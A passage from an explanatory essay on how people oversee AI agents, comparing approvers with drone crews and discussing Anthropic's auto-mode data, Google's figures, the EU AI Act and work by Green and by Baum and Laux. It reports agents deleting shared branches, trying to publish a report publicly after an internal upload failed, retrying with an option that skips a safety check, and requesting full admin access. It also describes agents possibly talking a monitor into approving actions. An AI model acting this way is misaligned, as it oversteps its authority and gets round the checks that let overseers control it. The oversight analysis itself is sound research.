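Evidence from real use points the same way. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because an AI model graded the harm, and people who keep manual approval may do different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business runs on). That advice is compatible with the experiment, because checking three commands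 a day while rested is a different task from approving a sixtieth command in a row.

None of these figures measures how much of an agent's finished work people read, but there are some indirect signs. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25 percent more proposed code changes. If the same colleagues review them in the same hours, each change gets a fifth less review time. At Nuro, research agents run overnight and leave finished changes for people to review in the morning. Claude Code users already average 20 hours a week with the tool, so more approval prompts would compete with a lot of other work.

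The figures are also a poor guide to how a benefits officer or an accounts clerk approves an agent's work, because they come from one company and mostly concern programming. In early 2026, software engineering made up nearly half of agents' actions through Anthropic's public interface, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

### What Google's 88 percent counts

AI generated 75 percent of Google's new code by April 2026, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) says Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A heading in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that some parts of AI research are becoming automated, "but humans remain involved".

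The 88 percent figure is useful evidence of how much help the AI needs, but it measures involvement, not moral judgment. An engineer who tells an agent to use a different library has steered the change, and so has one who stops the change because it would expose customers' addresses. The figure counts both the same way, and it doesn't show whether the first engineer read the other 400 lines.

The figure could also move in the opposite direction from the quality of oversight. If agents asked more trivial questions, more changes would involve a human, but nobody would be judging them any better. If agents needed less help, the figure would fall even if reviewers became more careful. Engineers may also have checked the remaining 12 percent, since they can review a change without having helped to write it.

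To measure judgment, Google could plant flaws in a copy of its code and check whether engineers who had steered a change catch more or fewer of them than engineers seeing it for the first time. People who helped make something may understand it better but be slower to find fault with it.

### What the overseer sees, and how often they must decide

An agent's overseer often sees less of the consequences than a drone crew does. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent searched for matching branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A permission request for that command would show the branches' names, but not that a colleague had spent a week working on one of them.

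The same problem is more serious in a public service. Suppose an agent recommends stopping a housing benefit because the claimant's recorded income is too high. The officer who approves this sees a name, a number and a rule, while a Reaper crew would at least see the house. The officer needs to know how stopping the benefit would affect the claimant, including whether rent is due on Friday, and needs a way to check the income figure.

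People who oversee AI agents also make many more decisions than drone crews. A drone crew may spend a shift on one decision, while Anthropic says permission prompts require people to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Someone who gives 200 requests 15 seconds each spends 50 minutes a day on them and still can't investigate any. Close supervision also becomes less common as the work gets harder. On Anthropic's public interface, humans had some involvement in 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67 percent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler.

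### Whether they can check the agent's account

A drone crew can look for a child in the cab without relying on the targeting software, but an agent's overseer often begins with a summary written by the agent they are checking. When Anthropic designed auto mode, it worried that the agent might talk the checking software into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. The checker was worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's instructions when it could read the agent's messages and the results of its commands, so Anthropic shows it only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Human approvers could similarly look at what they asked for and what the agent did before reading its explanation.

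The overseer also has some advantages over a drone crew, which can't test a strike before carrying it out. The overseer can run the program on test data, compare a file before and after the agent's changes, and ask a second agent to look for faults. These checks help only if the tests and the second agent don't share the first agent's mistake.

Long experience with a system can weaken an overseer's independence too. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who supervises software that warns of danger to patients in intensive care. Over time the clinician comes to think about risk in the software's terms, even when overriding one of its alerts. An officer who has read 10,000 agent-written case summaries might similarly forget to ask about anything the summaries leave out. Occasionally working through a case from the original documents would help the officer keep an independent view.

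### What refusing costs, and who feels answerable

Refusing is usually much easier for a software developer than for a sensor operator, because no superior officer is in the room and no soldiers are under fire. Refusing may delay the developer's work by only a few minutes. In a call centre or a benefits office, though, workers may have a quota and may have to handle each case they refuse by hand. An assessor should look at whether workers with more refusals miss their targets, and what happens to them when they do.

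Agents pose an unusual problem because refusing one action may not prevent the result. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when that failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, a safety check stopped an agent from releasing a program, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. An overseer who refuses a command must therefore also be able to rule out the outcome, for example by telling the agent that the report must not leave the company.

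There is less evidence about whether overseers feel answerable. The Belgian cadets felt less responsible for simulated strikes when an AI advised them, and people who supervise agents may react the same way. But the person who approves an agent's action often also gave it the task, which could make them feel more responsible than a crew whose target came from somebody else.

Baum and Laux argue that the dual role is also a problem because someone whose approval keeps a process running is part of it, and may lack the distance to oversee it. A manager who needs the quarterly accounts by noon has a reason to approve whatever the agent produces at 11:45. If the manager had no realistic chance to check the accounts, naming them as the approver puts them in the moral crumple zone.

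### Where the comparison with drone crews fails

The biggest difference is that most actions by AI agents don't kill anyone, and many can be undone. Only 0.8 percent of the actions in Anthropic's study appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million. Claude classified the actions with access to only part of each system.

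An approver can be less sure of an action that is easy to undo. If a correct edit saves an hour and a wrong one takes half an hour to notice and undo, the earlier formula puts the threshold for approval at a one-in-three chance that the edit is correct. Approving an edit can therefore be reasonable even when the approver is only half sure of it. A drone pilot would be reckless to fire on a man in a farmhouse with the same confidence, because a strike can't be undone.

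Whether an action is reversible depends on its effects on people as well as on the software. A developer can restore a deleted file, but can't make people forget a password that was public for an hour. An office can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped, but the recipient may have lost their flat by then. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) includes "counterfactual reparation" among its demands on AI used in major life decisions. This means acknowledging and repairing the alternatives that a failed decision closed off, which takes much more than restoring a database entry.

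The other important difference is that an agent may know more than its reviewer. It may have read the whole program, while the reviewer has looked at one page. If the agent is right more often than the person and neither can explain why, a person who overrules it will usually make things worse. This could happen in targeting too, but a Reaper crew can at least learn to recognise a rifle, whereas a hospital manager can't learn enough programming in an afternoon to judge a new booking system line by line.

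The reviewer may still know better than the agent what they wanted and what they have a right to authorise. Anthropic tested its automatic checker on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and the checker missed 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A yes or no from the user would have settled whether they wanted that. Reviewers may therefore be much more useful if the software asks them "Did you want to overwrite your colleagues' work?" than if it shows them the command.

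### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act, which it passed in 2024, has rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
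- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene or stop the system safely

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

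These rules cover much of what an overseer needs to know, as well as the power to refuse. They don't set a minimum time per decision or require proof that overseers catch mistakes at a particular rate. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it wouldn't protect anyone from a badly reviewed strike. Most coding agents also fall outside the high-risk rules, but an agent that ranks job applicants would probably come under them.

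Baum and Laux contrast Article 14 with Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". They argue that Article 22, as worded, concerns whether a person took part, while Article 14 concerns whether that person was effective. A clerk who clicks "approve" on every case might satisfy Article 22 but not Article 14. By their definition, an overseer must be able to substantially reduce the risks, but they admit that "substantially" is hard to define because there is no agreed measure of what is safe enough.

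The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the date for high-risk uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. An organisation should confirm which dates are in force before planning around them. A delay would give it more time to test whether its overseers catch the AI's mistakes.

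### Green's objection, and some replies

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, argued that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect. By assuming that people can, the policies make it acceptable for governments to use flawed algorithms. An agency can answer complaints about a biased system by pointing to the official who signs off each case, and that official takes the blame if something goes wrong.

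Anthropic's experiment supports the first claim, at least for people who approve long streams of commands. Whether the second holds depends on what a rule requires. Baum and Laux's reading of Article 14 offers one reply to Green. If the law demands effective oversight, an official who rubber-stamps decisions is evidence that the organisation has broken it. But this reply works only if regulators test the officials, rather than just checking that somebody has the job title and a stop button.

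Organisations can also put overseers at several levels. Baum and Laux suggest that one person could watch individual decisions, another could look for patterns across them, and a third could check whether the organisation follows the law. The second person might notice that an agent rejects far more claims from one district, even though each rejection looks reasonable to the official handling it. This helps only if the people higher up are independent and have the power to suspend the system.

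Green proposes a similar remedy. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works before a democratic review decided whether to allow it. Green objects to treating an official's presence as the justification for using the algorithm, but isn't calling for agencies to remove the official and let the algorithm run alone. Public review is slow, however, and an agent may change several times a year. One workable compromise would be to require the full review for each new use and a new seeded test after each major update.

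Ji raises a problem that better-trained officials wouldn't solve. Much of the argument about human control concerns the professional who uses the system, but Ji thinks it matters more whether the person subject to the decision can understand it, question it and help to reshape it. A benefits officer could meet all five conditions and still approve a wrong decision because the claimant had no chance to explain that the extra income was a one-off payment. The claimant knows the decisive fact in this case, so a quick and affordable appeal may protect people better than another approver would.

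### Which decisions to reserve for people

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that agents require more than a human in the loop. They studied a computational biology laboratory and set out three ways to oversee an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering it. These matter because a user who gives an agent a goal leaves it some freedom in how to reach it. They also point out that an agent works quickly across many systems, so a small mistake, such as an altered data file, can spread before anyone sees it.

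A person can also give up control over individual actions and keep it over something more important. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. On this account, losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a shop manager who doesn't approve each refund can still control the refund policy, as long as they learn what the agent is doing and can change it.

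People should keep the decisions that are hard to undo and that depend on what someone wants or owes to others. Examples include dismissing an employee, stopping a family's benefits, publishing confidential records, deleting colleagues' work and, in the extreme case, ordering a strike on a person. Giving an agent wider powers also qualifies, because it affects every later decision.

Reserving human review for irreversible actions would leave enough time to do it carefully. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and 0.8 percent are irreversible. Spending ten minutes on each of those eight takes 80 minutes, while spending 15 seconds on each of the 1,000 takes more than four hours. Fifteen seconds is also too short to review any action properly. This approach depends on the software sorting actions correctly, since an irreversible action labeled as routine never reaches the reviewer. The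 assessor should plant some of these mislabeled actions as well.

Limits set in advance suit dangers that people can foresee and actions that happen too fast to review. A company can cap what an agent spends, keep it out of the live customer database or forbid it to send data outside the company. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode caught this, but denying Claude the power to grant that role would have made the check unnecessary. Somebody still has to revise the limits as the agent finds new ways to do its work.

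Sampling suits large numbers of similar decisions in which a single mistake does little harm, such as small refunds. If an agent makes 10,000 refunds a month and a reviewer checks 300 of them at random without finding an error, the true error rate is probably below 1 percent. That could still mean almost 100 wrong refunds. Baum and Laux note that reviews after the fact correct the system's future behaviour but come too late for the decision already made, so sampling is unsuitable where somebody could lose their home because of one error.

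The remaining option is to make more actions reversible. In auto mode, Claude Code can edit files inside a project without a check, because version control stores earlier versions and lets people review the edits later. An email system could hold an agent's messages for half an hour before sending them, and a database could keep deleted records for a month. A benefits office could keep paying a claimant until a person has reviewed the agent's recommendation to stop. The office would lose a few weeks' money if the agent was right, but a mistaken recommendation would not leave a family unable to pay the rent.
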